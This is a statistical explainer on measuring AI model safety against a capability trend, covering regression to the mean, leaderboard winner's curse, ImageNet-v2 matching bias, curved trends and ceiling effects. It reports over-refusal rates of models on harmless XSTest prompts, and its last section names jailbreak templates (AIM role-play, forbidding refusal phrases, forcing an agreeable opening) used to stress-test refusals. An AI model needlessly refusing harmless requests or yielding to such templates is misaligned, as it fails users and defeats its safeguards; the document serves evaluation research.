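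Regression to the mean is easy to mistake for a real change. Fontanari and Santos recount how Horace Secrist in 1933 mistook temporary noise in business results for a lasting convergence on mediocrity, until Harold Hotelling exposed the fallacy. Francis Galton, who described the effect in human height in 1886, at first thought it was a biological process that kept populations stable. He gave up that idea when he saw that the effect also appeared in reverse, with tall sons having fathers who were closer to average. Similarly, the AI models with the highest residuals on the second round of tests should, on average, have had lower ones on the first.

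### A residual collects noise from both tests

In the running example, the capability score has a reliability of 0.80. The safety score has a reliability of 0.91, because 169 of its 185 units of variance come from stable differences between models. Both scores are fairly reliable, but the residual computed from them has a reliability of only 0.44.

| Part of the residual | Variance | Same on a retest? | Average share of a residual of +15 |
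|---|---|---|---|
| u, the safety that capability doesn't explain | 25.0 | yes | 5.4 |
| Capability effect left by the flattened line | 5.8 | yes | 1.2 |
| Error in the capability score | 23.0 | no | 5.0 |
| Noise in the safety test | 16.0 | no | 3.4 |
| Total | 69.8 | | 15.0 |

The stable parts add up to 30.8, so the residual's reliability is 30.8 / 69.8 = 0.44. Most of the stable variation in the safety score came from capability, so subtracting the trend removes 138 of the 169 stable units. It leaves all of the safety test's noise and adds 23 units of noise from the capability test.

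If all the parts are normally distributed, each contributes to a large residual in proportion to its variance, which gives the last column. A model picked for a residual of +15 should therefore have a residual of about 0.44 × 15 = +6.6 when both tests are repeated and the trend line stays the same.

Such models have an average capability score of 50, because residuals are unrelated to the capability score. But bad luck on the capability test lowered their scores by about 10 points, so their true capability averages 60. On the retest, their capability score rises by 10 points, which raises their predicted safety score by 5 points. Their actual safety score drops by 3.4 points. Both changes lower the residual, so an analyst who repeated only the safety test would get a residual of 11.6 and miss more than half of the fall.

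These figures are averages. For a single model picked at +15, the retest residual has a mean of +6.6 and an SD of about 7.5, so roughly one in five such models would fall below the trend when retested.

Models picked from the bottom of the list with residuals of −15 should measure about −6.6 the second time. If a developer applies a useless safety patch to these models before retesting them, they will appear to improve by about 8.4 points. Retesting equally low-scoring models without the patch would show the same gain.

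For other panels, the reliability of a least-squares residual depends on the reliabilities of the two scores, R_S for safety and λ for capability, and on the correlation r_XS between them. If the two tests' errors are independent,

reliability of the residual = (R_S − (2 − λ)·r_XS²) / (1 − r_XS²)

| Correlation between the two scores | Both tests have reliability 0.95 | Both tests have reliability 0.85 |
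|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.32 |

Residuals are least reliable for the benchmarks that track capability most closely, which are also the ones that most need adjusting. Ren and colleagues found rank correlations with capability slightly above 0.8 for TruthfulQA and ETHICS. At that level, the residuals' reliability depends heavily on whether the tests' reliability is 0.95 or 0.85, which is hard to determine from one run per model, as the previous section showed.

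### Why the top of a long leaderboard exaggerates more

Comparing more models makes an extreme residual more likely to arise by chance. In the running example, the best residual among five models averages +9.7 and should fall to +4.3 on a retest. The best of 20 averages +15.6 and should fall to +6.9, and the best of 100 averages +21 and should fall to +9.2. The top residual shrinks by 56% each time, but the exaggeration grows from about 5 points with five models to nearly 12 with 100.

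In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured this winner's curse on 14 capability benchmarks. They randomly split each benchmark's tasks in half, ranked the models on one half and scored them again on the other. Across 200 splits per benchmark, the first-ranked model's score was off by an average of 2.38 percentage points. For ranks two to five, the error was between 1.10 and 1.43 points. Full benchmarks are less noisy than halves, and by the paper's scaling rule the first-ranked model's error on them would be about 1.7 points.

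An error of that size can determine which entry ranks first. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software engineering tasks, two of the 173 entries tied for first place at 79.2% in a snapshot from February 2026. Xu and colleagues estimate that luck accounts for 0.9 points of that score. The record rose 13 times in 2025, seven of those times by less than 0.9 points.

The number of tasks can matter more than the number of models. The two largest corrections, 3.86 and 3.07 points, were for benchmarks with only 50 tasks, one of which had seven models. The correction for AlpacaEval 2, with 208 models and 805 tasks, was about half a point. Safety tests often have closer to 50 tasks than 805. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, AgentHarm had 44 behaviours and the jailbreak criterion had 50 prompts.

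These results are for ordinary scores, whereas a residual also contains noise from the capability test. Xu and colleagues used answers the models had already given, so their corrections leave out any variation between runs.

### The ImageNet-v2 case

Selection on a noisy score can also distort a comparison when nobody is trying to pick the best performer. The best-documented example in machine learning involves the image recognition benchmark ImageNet. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set of 10,000 images to see whether years of competition had tuned classifiers to the old one. They drew candidate images from a similar period on Flickr, the photo site that ImageNet had used.

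The researchers wanted the new images to be as easy to recognize as the original ImageNet images. At least ten paid annotators saw each candidate in a grid of 48 images and selected the images that showed a given object. The share of annotators who selected an image is its selection frequency. The researchers included some original images in the grids, estimated the spread of their selection frequencies for each class, and sampled ten new images per class to match it. The average selection frequency was 0.73 for the new set and 0.71 for the original.

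Accuracy nonetheless fell by 11.8 points on average. The best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. Overfitting to the old test seemed an unlikely cause, because the models stayed in almost the same order and each point gained on the old test came with a gain of 1.1 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder for reasons they couldn't identify. Accuracy also depended strongly on selection frequency. When they used only the images that annotators selected most often, with an average frequency of 0.93, accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test.

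*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) traced most of the drop to the matching. Ten annotators give only an estimate of an image's selection frequency. The Flickr pool contained many unclear images, so a Flickr image's score of 0.75 was probably too high. The same score was probably too low for an ImageNet image, because those images had already passed a quality filter. Matching images by score therefore left the Flickr images harder to recognize.

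Their analogy uses one pile of coins rigged to always land heads and another pile of fair coins. Somebody flips each coin ten times and keeps only the fair coins that land heads every time, about one in a thousand. These fair coins now have the same record as the rigged ones, so no analysis of those ten flips could tell them apart. If they were flipped another ten times, the fair coins would land heads about five times each on average.

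The paper also works out a simple model of the bias. Suppose that true selection frequencies follow a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution for the original images and a Beta(α, β) distribution for Flickr images. (Beta distributions describe quantities between 0 and 1.) If n annotators rate each image, the matched set is a mixture:

n/(n + α + β) × original distribution + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × Flickr distribution

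With α = β = 2, the original images have an average true frequency of 0.60 and the Flickr images 0.50. With ten annotators, 29% of the matched images follow the unfiltered Flickr distribution, and the matched set as a whole averages 0.57. With 40 annotators, that share falls to 9%, and adding more annotators shrinks the bias further but never eliminates it.

To measure the bias, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 annotators rate every new image and a sample of the original ones. The average selection frequency was 80.7% for the new images and 85.2% for the originals, so the new images, which had previously led by two points, now trailed by 4.5. Both figures are much higher than in 2019, probably because the new study screened its annotators and paid them more, but the annotators couldn't tell which set an image came from. The bias also showed up in the 2019 data. When the researchers repeated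 the matching with five annotators per image instead of ten, the accuracy gap widened from 12 points to 14.

They then estimated what accuracy would have been if the true selection frequencies had matched. Reweighting the new images by their 40-annotator frequencies cut the gap from 11.7 points to 5.7. Frequencies estimated from 40 ratings are still noisy, so they applied the jackknife, which estimates bias from how the result changes when one annotator at a time is left out, and the gap fell to 4.6 points. Finally, they modelled the true frequencies as a mixture of three beta distributions, with each observed frequency a random draw around the true one. This left 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original 11.7 ± 1.0 unexplained.

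The correction also lowered the slope of the trend between the two tests from 1.13 ± 0.05 to 1.01 ± 0.09, which weakened the evidence against overfitting. The final estimate depends on the chosen distributions and does not account for some annotators being more lenient than others. Engstrom and colleagues think accounting for this would probably explain more of the gap.

Later papers accept this mechanism and look for further causes. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) warns that its own annotations have the same problem, since a low new rating for an image that once passed the filter is more likely to be an underestimate. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) repeats the corrected figure and mentions that the two sets may differ in how many images have several valid labels. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image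 Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) tested that idea on 315 models, whose ordinary accuracy fell by 6 to 14 points between the two sets. Accepting any valid label reduced the range to 0 to 11 points, and a measure that also considers an image's other labels reduced it to 0 to 6. A cluttered image could both be selected less often and have several valid labels, so the two explanations may overlap and their reductions shouldn't be added together.

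### Matching models on a noisy capability score

An analyst might compare the safety of older and newer models in the same way, by pairing models with equal capability scores. Suppose half the panel in the running example are older models with an average true capability of 40, and the other half are newer models with an average of 60. To keep the panel's overall SD at 20, the variance within each group must be 300. The capability error has a variance of 100, so the reliability within each group is 300/(300 + 100) = 0.75.

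If both models in a pair score 50, the older one is above its group's average of 40. Luck probably raised its score, so its expected true capability is 40 + 0.75 × 10 = 47.5. The newer one is below its group's average of 60, so its expected true capability is 60 − 0.75 × 10 = 52.5. This five-point difference in capability corresponds to three points of safety. The difference is the same for pairs matched at any other score, so averaging over more pairs doesn't remove it.

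As with the coins, we can't detect the problem from the scores used to match the models. On a second capability test with different questions, the newer models would score about five points higher.

### How this relates to attenuation

Fontanari and Santos show that regression to the mean and the flattening of a slope have the same mathematical form when the horizontal score contains random error. In the running example, regressing a repeat of the capability test on the first test gives a slope of λ, or 0.8, and regressing safety on the first test gives 0.8 times the true slope. Clinical researchers usually encounter regression to the mean, while ecologists usually encounter flattened slopes, and the two fields have developed separate corrections.

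The Berry correction, the clinical correction mentioned earlier, can mislead when applied to safety trends because it assumes a true slope of 1. That is right for a drug that affects every patient equally, but the slope of a safety trend depends on the units of the two tests, so there is no reason to expect it to be 1. In Fontanari and Santos's form, the correction adds 1 − r_XS to the fitted slope. In the running example, this gives 0.69 instead of 0.6. It would give 1 if capability had no effect on safety, and about +1.3 if the true slope were −0.6.

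Attenuation and regression to the mean share a formula but are different problems. Attenuation affects a panel even if nobody singles out a model, and dividing the slope by λ corrects it. Regression to the mean in residuals arises only when a model is selected for its extreme residual, and it remains after the slope is corrected. With the corrected slope of 0.6, the residual's reliability is 0.32, and a model picked at +15 should fall to +4.9 when measured again. A perfect capability score would leave the slope unbiased, but noise in the safety test would still bring a model picked at +15 down to about +9. Adding models to the panel has no effect on attenuation but makes the top residual more exaggerated.

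### Retesting, splitting and shrinking

The most direct remedy is to retest the selected models on fresh questions, for both safety and capability. Rerunning the old questions would only average out variation between runs, so a model that those questions happened to favor would be favored again. The new residual should be reported alone, because averaging it with the first would bring back part of the exaggeration. If the analyst retests ten models and reports only the best, that model's new residual tends to be exaggerated too.

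Using longer tests from the start reduces the problem. Xu and colleagues calculate that halving the winner's expected inflation takes about four times as many tasks. In the running example, making both tests four times as long would raise the residual's reliability from 0.44 to 0.68 if all the error came from the choice of questions.

When new questions are unavailable, an analyst can select models on half of the existing questions and estimate their residuals on the other half. A single split wastes data, and the result depends on which questions land in each half. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses many splits in a method called SIREN, designed for developers who try many prompts on a benchmark and report the best result. SIREN freezes a shortlist of candidates and then repeatedly splits a separate pool of questions in two. In each split, it uses one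 part to give better candidates higher weights and the other part to score them. It then averages the results over the splits.

Different splits may favour different candidates, so that average describes how good a choice made this way will usually be, not how good one named model is. The method's statistical guarantees require weights that change smoothly with the scores, so they don't automatically cover a rule that always takes the top candidate. For residuals, the analyst would have to split both tests. Halving the number of questions would reduce u's share of the residual variance in the running example from 36% to 24%, making the selection worse. Splitting also can't detect a problem that affected a whole run.

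An analyst can shrink the residuals without further testing by multiplying each one by its reliability, so +15 becomes +6.6. In the running example, this reduces the typical error in estimating the stable part of the residual from 6.2 points to 4.1. If the normal model is right, the shrunken value needs no extra correction for the length of the leaderboard, because the best of 100 models tends to have a larger residual than the best of a shorter list, and shrinkage takes more points off a larger residual. The stable part includes the leftover capability effect, which a retest would also reproduce. To estimate u alone, the analyst multiplies by 0.36 instead, which gives +5.4.

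Shrinking the residuals can change the models' ranking only if some models' scores are noisier than others. Llama-3.1-8B gave only 116 valid outputs on InjecAgent, so its residual should shrink more than the residual of a model with 300 valid outputs.

Shrinkage depends on an accurate estimate of reliability. Split-half estimates miss variation between whole runs, so they are probably too high, which makes the shrinkage too weak. Testing the whole panel twice with different questions and correlating the two sets of residuals gives a better estimate. Shrinkage also assumes that each model resembles the rest of the panel. An exceptionally safe model would have its residual cut by more than half, like every other model's, and its developer would need a retest to show that the first result was real.

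## Curved trends fitted as straight lines

Retesting a model usually shrinks a residual that was large by luck, but not one that comes from fitting the wrong shape of trend. That residual depends on where the model sits on the capability scale, so it reappears on fresh questions and in both halves of a split test, and it looks like a stable property of the model.

Suppose five models have true capabilities of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, which the analyst knows exactly. Their safety scores follow an S-shaped curve with no noise:

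safety = 1 / (1 + exp(−(C − 50)/10))

No model is safer or less safe than its capability implies, so every residual should be zero. The table shows the result of fitting a straight line by least squares.

| Capability | Safety score | Line predicts | Residual (points) | Logit of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8% | −3.8% | +5.6 | −4 |
| 30 | 11.9% | 23.1% | −11.2 | −2 |
| 50 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 | 0 |
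| 70 | 88.1% | 76.9% | +11.2 | +2 |
| 90 | 98.2% | 103.8% | −5.6 | +4 |

The line makes the model at 70 look 22 points safer for its capability than the model at 30, and it predicts a score above 100% for the strongest model, even though it accounts for 96% of the variance. In the running example, the real differences between models had an SD of 5 points, so an error this large would hide them.

The errors also depend on which part of the curve the panel covers. The model at 50 has a residual of zero when the line is fitted to all five models, −4.7 points when it is fitted only to the models at 50, 70 and 90, and +4.7 points when it is fitted only to those at 10, 30 and 50.

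Curvature can show up in a plot of the residuals against the capability score, unlike the flattening caused by noise in that score. In this example the residuals' signs run plus, minus, zero, plus, minus, though noise makes such a pattern harder to see on a real panel. Many analysts test for curvature by adding a squared term to the regression, but here its coefficient would be exactly zero, because the curve bends upwards in its lower half and downwards by the same amount in its upper half. A cubed term would detect this curvature.

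### Logit and probit scales

The last column of the table rises by exactly 2 for every 20 points of capability, so a line fitted to the logits leaves no residuals at all. For a proportion p, the two common transformations are

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

probit(p) = Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Both turn the range from 0 to 1 into the whole number line. An increase from 50% to 73% is one logit unit, and so is an increase from 95% to 98.1%. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller and colleagues transformed both axes because a score with a fixed minimum and maximum can follow a straight line only over a limited range.

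There is also a reason to expect a straight line between the probits of accuracies on two tests. Suppose a model with ability θ answers every question whose difficulty is below θ. If the difficulties on a test are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s, the model's accuracy is Φ((θ − m)/s), and its probit is (θ − m)/s, which is linear in θ. The probit of its accuracy on a second such test is also linear in θ, so plotting the two probits against each other for models of different ability gives a straight line. Recht and colleagues proposed a model of this kind for ImageNet. If the difficulties had a logistic distribution, the logit would be the right transform instead.

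Pick the wrong one of the two transforms, and it usually causes little error within the range of the data. A probit line fitted to the five models above leaves residuals of +2.2 points at a capability of 70 and −0.2 at 90, compared with +11.2 and −5.6 for the untransformed line.

The derivation is less convincing for a trend of safety on capability. It assumes that one ability determines both scores, but analysts compute residuals because they believe something besides capability affects safety. The capability score may also be a principal component, which isn't a proportion, so the analyst can transform only the safety score. Whether that straightens the trend depends on the data.

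Language models provide one test of the probit scale. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) evaluated more than 100 models from the leaderboard of SQuAD, a test in which a model answers questions by marking a span of a Wikipedia passage. They used new questions, written in the same way, about passages from other sources. On Amazon product reviews, a straight line accounted for 0.89 of the variance on the ordinary scale and 0.94 on the probit scale. These shares are only roughly comparable because they measure variance in different units, but the plotted points also look straighter on the probit scale. The argument about question difficulty doesn't strictly apply to these results, because the models were graded by F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping answers.

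Members of the research team also answered questions, averaging 95.1 on the original ones and 92.1 on the Amazon ones. The best model on the original test scored 95.1 there but fell to 81.7 on the Amazon questions. The humans were well above the trend on either scale, but most differences between models are much smaller.

Changing the scale can straighten a curved trend, but it can't make scattered scores predictable. For wildlife photographs from new camera locations, Miller and colleagues' probit line accounted for only 54% of the variance among 63 models trained from scratch.

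### How the scale changes a residual

Residuals in percentage points and residuals in logits can rank models differently even when the trend is the same. Suppose one model scores 58% where the trend predicts 50%, and another scores 97% where it predicts 94%. The first model is further above the trend in percentage points (8 versus 3), but the second is further above it in logits (0.72 versus 0.32).

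Both rankings are correct. The first model fails eight fewer tests per hundred than the trend predicts, and the second fails three fewer. But the second model's failures are half the predicted number, three instead of six, while the first model's are only 16% below prediction. A company estimating how many harmful answers it will have to handle may care about the difference in points. A researcher comparing training methods may prefer the proportional measure, because a strong model has few failures left to remove. Taori and colleagues' residuals are in points, although they fitted their trend on the logit scale.

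A residual can change sign when the analyst refits the trend on a new scale, because the predictions change. Changing units alone can't do this. For example, suppose a sixth model has a capability of 70 and a safety score of 85%. It is 8.1 points above the straight line in the table, which predicts 76.9%, but 3.1 points below the true curve, which predicts 88.1%.

### How much a good fit proves

A high R² (the share of variance accounted for) doesn't guarantee that the residuals are small enough to ignore. In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) reanalyzed 66 ImageNet models on the original and re-collected tests. A straight line on the ordinary scale had an R² of 0.988 and a largest residual of 0.044, or 4.4 percentage points. On the probit scale, R² was 0.998 and the largest residual was 0.01. The largest error on the ordinary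 scale was about twice the 2.1 points by which the best of the accurate models in Taori and colleagues' list beat its baseline.

Their explanation starts from the fact that image classifiers tend to succeed on the same images. In every pair of the 66 models, the weaker model was right and the stronger one wrong on fewer than 9% of images. In 76% of pairs, this happened on fewer than 5% of images.

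Now take three models, and suppose for simplicity that each stronger model recognizes everything the weaker ones do. The middle model adds one block of images to those the weakest recognizes, and the strongest adds another block. If the new test makes each block at most 20% larger or smaller, the trend between any two neighbouring models must have a slope between 0.8 and 1.2. The middle model then can't be far from the line through the other two. In general, if the accuracy gaps are a and b and the blocks change by at most a fraction δ,

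distance from the line ≤ δ × 2ab / (a + b)

With δ = 0.2, the limit is 4 points for gaps of 20 points and 2 points for gaps of 10. This is why a curved trend looks straight over a narrow range of accuracies. The full bound adds small terms for images that don't fit the pattern.

This argument implies that models fall close to a line, but not that the trend is straight on the probit scale. For realistic values, the probit curve happened to run close to the edge of the region the bound allows. Mania and Sra conclude that the curve's good fit "might be a fortuitous consequence of the models saturating our bounds." They also fitted two straight pieces on the ordinary scale, joined at the sixth least accurate model, and got an R² of 0.997, which differed from that of the probit fit by only 0.0004.

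When two shapes fit the data almost equally well, the data can't show which one is right. This hardly matters within the panel, since both shapes give nearly the same residuals. But it makes the good fit weak evidence for the theory behind the probit scale, and a weak reason to apply it to new tests or stronger models. The bound also gives little support to safety trends, because it concerns the same task on somewhat different data, and a jailbreak test is a different task from an exam rather than a reweighted version of it.

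### A curve that the probit scale doesn't straighten

Some trends stay curved after the transformation. For *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 image classifiers on each of six datasets, varying the architecture, training time and other settings. In the main experiments, about 90% of the training images came from a majority group and 10% from a minority group. The shifted test set had equal numbers from each group.

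Three of the datasets contained a spurious correlation, a feature that predicts the right answer in most training images without being the reason for it. In MetaShift, for instance, most cats were indoors and most dogs outdoors. The other two were Waterbirds and one version of Modified-CIFAR4, a set of bird, car, horse and plane images. The remaining datasets (PACS, OfficeHome and a second version of Modified-CIFAR4) had rare groups but no spurious correlation.

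On datasets with a spurious correlation, minority accuracy plotted against majority accuracy formed a curve that the paper calls a "moon shape". At first, models that did better on the majority did consistently worse on the minority, but at higher majority accuracy the two rose together. After the probit transformation, the trend was still curved for the three datasets with a spurious correlation but became linear for the other three. The probit scale preserves order, so it can't straighten a relation that first falls and then rises.

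Ordinary accuracy hides part of this shape because it mixes the two groups. Suppose majority accuracy rises from 80% to 90% while minority accuracy falls from 60% to 55%. Accuracy rises by 8.5 points on a test with the original 90:10 mix, but by only 2.5 on the balanced test. If the two groups' accuracies then reach 95% and 75%, accuracy rises by 6.5 points on the original mix and 12.5 on the balanced test. The slope of balanced accuracy against original-mix accuracy has increased from 0.3 to 1.9, so models in the middle would fall below a line fitted through the whole range and look unusually fragile.

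To check that the shortcut caused the curve, Liang and colleagues changed only its strength. They kept the training set at 6,000 vehicle images and 4,000 animal images, split evenly between two classes, and varied how closely the classes matched the vehicle–animal distinction. The closer the match, the more the trend curved. The curve also appeared in models trained from scratch and in those trained with algorithms designed to resist distribution shift. Liang and colleagues warn that people who predict accuracy from a linear trend may systematically overestimate it when shortcuts are present.

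A safety benchmark could contain a similar shortcut. If most harmful requests use alarming words, a model can score well on them by refusing any request with those words, but it will then do badly on harmless requests that use the same words. A score combining both types of request might rise slowly with capability while models rely on the shortcut, then faster once they can tell the two types apart. The experiments all used images, so they don't show that safety trends have this shape, but they do give a reason to plot the data separately for each type of question.

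### Two sensitivity checks from 2026

*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (Ponnock, 2026) studied small image classifiers that learned to copy a teacher model's attention maps, which record the parts of an image the network draws on. Ponnock measured robustness as accuracy on shifted images divided by accuracy on ordinary ones. Across 15 runs that stopped at different points in training, the correlation between stopping time and this ratio was +0.978, so longer training seemed to make the models much more robust.

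Ponnock then repeated the calculation with residuals. For each of four shifted test sets, Ponnock fitted a line on the probit scale to predict shifted accuracy from ordinary accuracy, then scored each model by its average residual over the four sets. The correlation with stopping time became −0.56 when the lines were fitted to all 24 final models. It was −0.69 when the fit excluded the runs with an added training penalty and the full-length reruns, and −0.85 when it included only fine-tuned models and models trained from scratch.

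Using the ratio of shifted accuracy to ordinary accuracy assumes that the two are proportional, so that the trend is a straight line through zero. Suppose longer training raises a model's ordinary accuracy from 80% to 90% and its accuracy on the shifted images from 34% to 45%. The ratio rises from 0.43 to 0.50. But if other models average 34% on the shifted images at 80% ordinary accuracy and 47% at 90%, the model's residual falls from zero to −2 points, because its shifted accuracy improved by less than the trend predicts.

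Ponnock acknowledges that the check was not preregistered and that the 24 models had ordinary accuracies only between 82.5% and 89.3%, a narrow range for fitting a trend. The check still shows that the claim about longer training depends on which measure is used. The measured advantage of fine-tuned models over attention-copying ones also changed sign in two of three matched pairs of runs. The paper's main conclusions rely on comparisons at similar accuracy, where both measures give the same order of models.

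In the other study, the association kept the same sign but changed about fivefold in size. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, asked whether models that produce text in different ways also make different mistakes. They compared all 703 pairs of 38 models. For each pair, they used a compression program to measure how much structure the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts shared, adjusting for how often each character code appeared. The outcome was how often the two models gave the same wrong answer on ten other benchmarks, beyond what chance would produce.

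Strong and weak pairs of models fail differently, so the study adjusted for each pair's average accuracy and the accuracy gap between its two models. With a straight-line adjustment, the association between diversity and shared failure was −0.026. Adding a quadratic term made it −0.110, and adjusting by ranks made it −0.143. The paper's main estimate, −0.216, also adjusts for how similar the models' answers were in meaning. Elsewhere, the paper reports −0.148 when adjusting by ranks for capability alone (95% interval −0.245 to −0.050). If the straight-line estimate is about as uncertain, a reader who saw only that estimate would conclude there was no detectable association.

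Tieman and Markou prefer ranks because the relation between capability and shared failure appeared curved. In the five-model example, the ranks for safety and capability are identical, so all the rank residuals are zero, as they should be. But if the model at 70 improved its safety score from 88% to 97%, its rank wouldn't change and its residual would still be zero. They also note that ranks can fail to remove all of the capability effect when capability adds to the raw scores. The quadratic estimate is close to the rank estimate, which is some evidence that the straight-line estimate was the outlier.

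The adjustment reversed a finding in the first example, and a better-fitting adjustment revealed one in the second. An analyst therefore can't assume that a poorly fitting trend always exaggerates effects. Neither study examined a safety benchmark, but both used real models and ordinary methods. Reporting several versions of the adjustment took little extra work.

### New models beyond the range of the baseline

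People most want a residual for the newest model, which is often more capable than every model in the panel. The panel then contains no direct evidence about the expected safety score at that capability level, so the prediction comes entirely from the assumed shape of the trend.

Suppose the panel contains only the models at capabilities of 30, 50 and 70. Their scores of 11.9%, 50% and 88.1% lie exactly on a straight line, so R² is 1, all the residuals are zero, and no check on these three models could reveal a problem. The line predicts 126% for a new model at 90. That model scores 98.2%, as the true curve implies, so its residual is −28 points.

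An analyst can easily see that an impossible prediction is wrong. A transformed scale keeps predictions between 0 and 100%, but they can still be wrong, and the error is harder to notice. For example, a logit line and a probit line both pass through the three scores exactly and differ by less than one percentage point anywhere between those scores. At a capability of 90, however, the logit line predicts a failure rate of 1.8% and the probit line 0.9%. A new model that fails 1.3% of the time would therefore look better than expected if the analyst used the logit line, but worse than expected with the probit line.

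The new model may also follow a different relation because its developer built it differently. When Mania and Sra wrote, CLIP was the only model that showed improved robustness on the re-collected ImageNet test. OpenAI had trained it on 400 million captioned images, whereas ImageNet's training set has about a million. Mania and Sra guessed that CLIP made different mistakes from earlier models, in which case their explanation of why similar models fall near a line would not apply to it. CLIP's distance from the trend was probably a real gain. But when a model's capability is beyond the panel's range, a real gain in safety and a wrongly extended trend can produce the same residual, and telling them apart requires other models of similar capability.

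This problem affects any reuse of an older baseline. An analyst could infer little about the strongest models of 2026 from a trend fitted to Ren and colleagues' panel, which ends in 2024. The analyst can still report the new model's safety score alongside the range of scores predicted by several plausible trend shapes. If the score falls inside that range, the analyst can't reliably tell whether the residual is positive or negative.

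### More flexible trends and what they cost

A polynomial is the easiest way to add curvature, but it is risky. A cubic curve passes exactly through all five points in the first table, yet it peaks at a capability of about 85 and predicts only 84% at 100, where the true value is 99.3%.

Splines, which join short polynomial pieces smoothly at chosen points called knots, behave better. A natural spline continues as a straight line beyond the outermost knots. A spline can follow an S-shape without the analyst knowing its formula, but the analyst has to choose the number and position of the knots, and each additional knot makes it easier for the curve to follow noise. Liang and colleagues could smooth their results with splines because they had 500 models per dataset. With 20 models, the position of a single knot may determine whether a model is above or below the trend. Noise in the capability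 score also makes a steep curve look gentler, and a spline doesn't correct for this.

A monotone fit assumes only that expected safety never falls as capability rises, or never rises if the trend goes the other way. Isotonic regression, the standard version, averages neighbouring models whenever their scores are out of order. Models A to E from the start of the report scored 52, 55, 66, 65 and 77. Only C and D are out of order, so the method predicts 65.5 for both and predicts the other scores exactly. The residuals are 0, 0, +0.5, −0.5 and 0, compared with +1, −2, +3, −4 and +2 from the straight line. The monotone fit therefore removes nearly all the differences the analyst wanted to measure. It is also wrong for a relation that falls and then rises, like the one between minority and majority accuracy.

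Another option is to compare a model only with others of nearly the same capability, which requires no assumption about the shape of the whole trend. The match has to be close where the trend is steep. In the middle of the S-shaped curve, a difference of 2 capability points corresponds to about 5 points of safety. Matching on a noisy capability score also brings back the bias described in the previous section. In addition, few panels have many models at the same level.

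Ponnock's saved checkpoints allowed close matches, but the results were still noisy. At an ordinary accuracy of about 82.5%, the robustness ratios of three attention-copying models that differed only in their random seed ranged from 0.437 to 0.480. Fine-tuned models were ahead by 2.4 points in one pair but behind by 0.9 and 3.9 in the others. At about 88%, the three differences were all within half a point. A comparison at only one of these levels could therefore have been misleading. The stage of training mattered too. Two fine-tuned models with almost the same ordinary accuracy, only one of which had finished its training schedule, differed by 2 points in robustness.

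A flexible trend is most dangerous when the safety effect being measured is related to capability. Suppose the true trend is straight, models are spread evenly over the capability range, and a new safety method adds 10 points to every model in the upper half. Fitting one straight line to all the models gives a steeper line than the true trend, so the average residuals of the two halves differ by only 2.5 points. With a cubic curve the difference is 1.4 points, and a sufficiently flexible spline would remove almost all of it.

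Fitting the trend only to untreated models, as Taori and colleagues did, avoids this if some of them are as capable as the treated ones. If every model above a certain capability received the treatment, the analyst can't separate its effect from a bend in the trend, whatever curve they fit. They would need an untreated model at that level, or a version of a treated model from before the treatment.

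## Scores that reach the top or bottom of a test

A well-chosen curve can fit a trend that levels off near 100%, but it can't recover differences between models that the test didn't measure. Two models that refuse every harmful request get the same score, even if one of them would comply with a slightly cleverer request. This loss of differences near a test's maximum is called a ceiling effect. A ceiling effect on the safety test hides real differences in safety. On the capability test, it gives models of different capability the same predicted safety score, so a difference caused by capability can be mistaken for a difference in safety.

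### A ceiling on the safety test

A model with a predicted score of 97% can have a residual of at most +3 points, however safe it is, but it can fall far below the trend.

In a hypothetical example, an analyst tests eight models, two at each of four capability levels that are known exactly. One model in each pair had ordinary safety training, and the other had better training that adds 10 points to its score. The test has a maximum score of 100. Without that limit, the ordinary models would score 70, 82, 94 and 106, the slope would be 0.6, and every residual would be −5 or +5.

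| Capability | Ordinary model's score | Residual | Safer model's score | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | −7 | 80 | +3 |
| 50 | 82 | −3.5 | 92 | +6.5 |
| 70 | 94 | 0 | 100 | +6 |
| 90 | 100 | −2.5 | 100 | −2.5 |

The ceiling lowers the fitted slope from 0.6 to 0.425. At a capability of 90, the line predicts 102.5, so the safer model has a perfect score but a negative residual. An analyst would conclude that the better training adds 10 points to the weaker models, 6 points at a capability of 70, and nothing to the strongest model.

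A curve through each pair's average would avoid the impossible prediction. The residuals would be ±5 at the two lower levels, ±3 at 70 and zero at 90, so the two strongest models would still look equally safe.

Wang and colleagues ran into this kind of ceiling when they checked whether models with good AgentHarm scores simply refuse everything. They used XSTest, which contains openly harmful prompts as well as harmless ones that look harmful. Every model refused between 83% and 100% of the harmful prompts, with an SD of only 4.5 points. After adjustment for capability, these refusal rates had a correlation of +0.24 with AgentHarm safety across 17 models. A stronger correlation would be expected because both tests involve harmful requests, but 17 models are too few to show whether the ceiling hid one. The same refusal rates had an adjusted correlation of +0.47 with the misalignment criterion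 (p = 0.052), so scores bunched near the ceiling may still help rank models.

The harmless prompts had the opposite problem, because most models' refusal rates were close to zero. Claude 3 Haiku refused 60% of these prompts and o3-mini refused 30%, but no other model refused more than 15%.

### What happened when the audit removed a ceiling

The audit's jailbreak test first used one template, a role-play prompt known as AIM, and 11 of the 22 models refused every request. The capability-adjusted correlation with AgentHarm safety was +0.50. Wang and colleagues then added two templates, one that forbids common refusal phrases and one that tells the model to begin its answer with an agreeable phrase, and averaged the scores over all three. No model had the maximum score after this change, and the correlation rose to +0.72 across 19 models.

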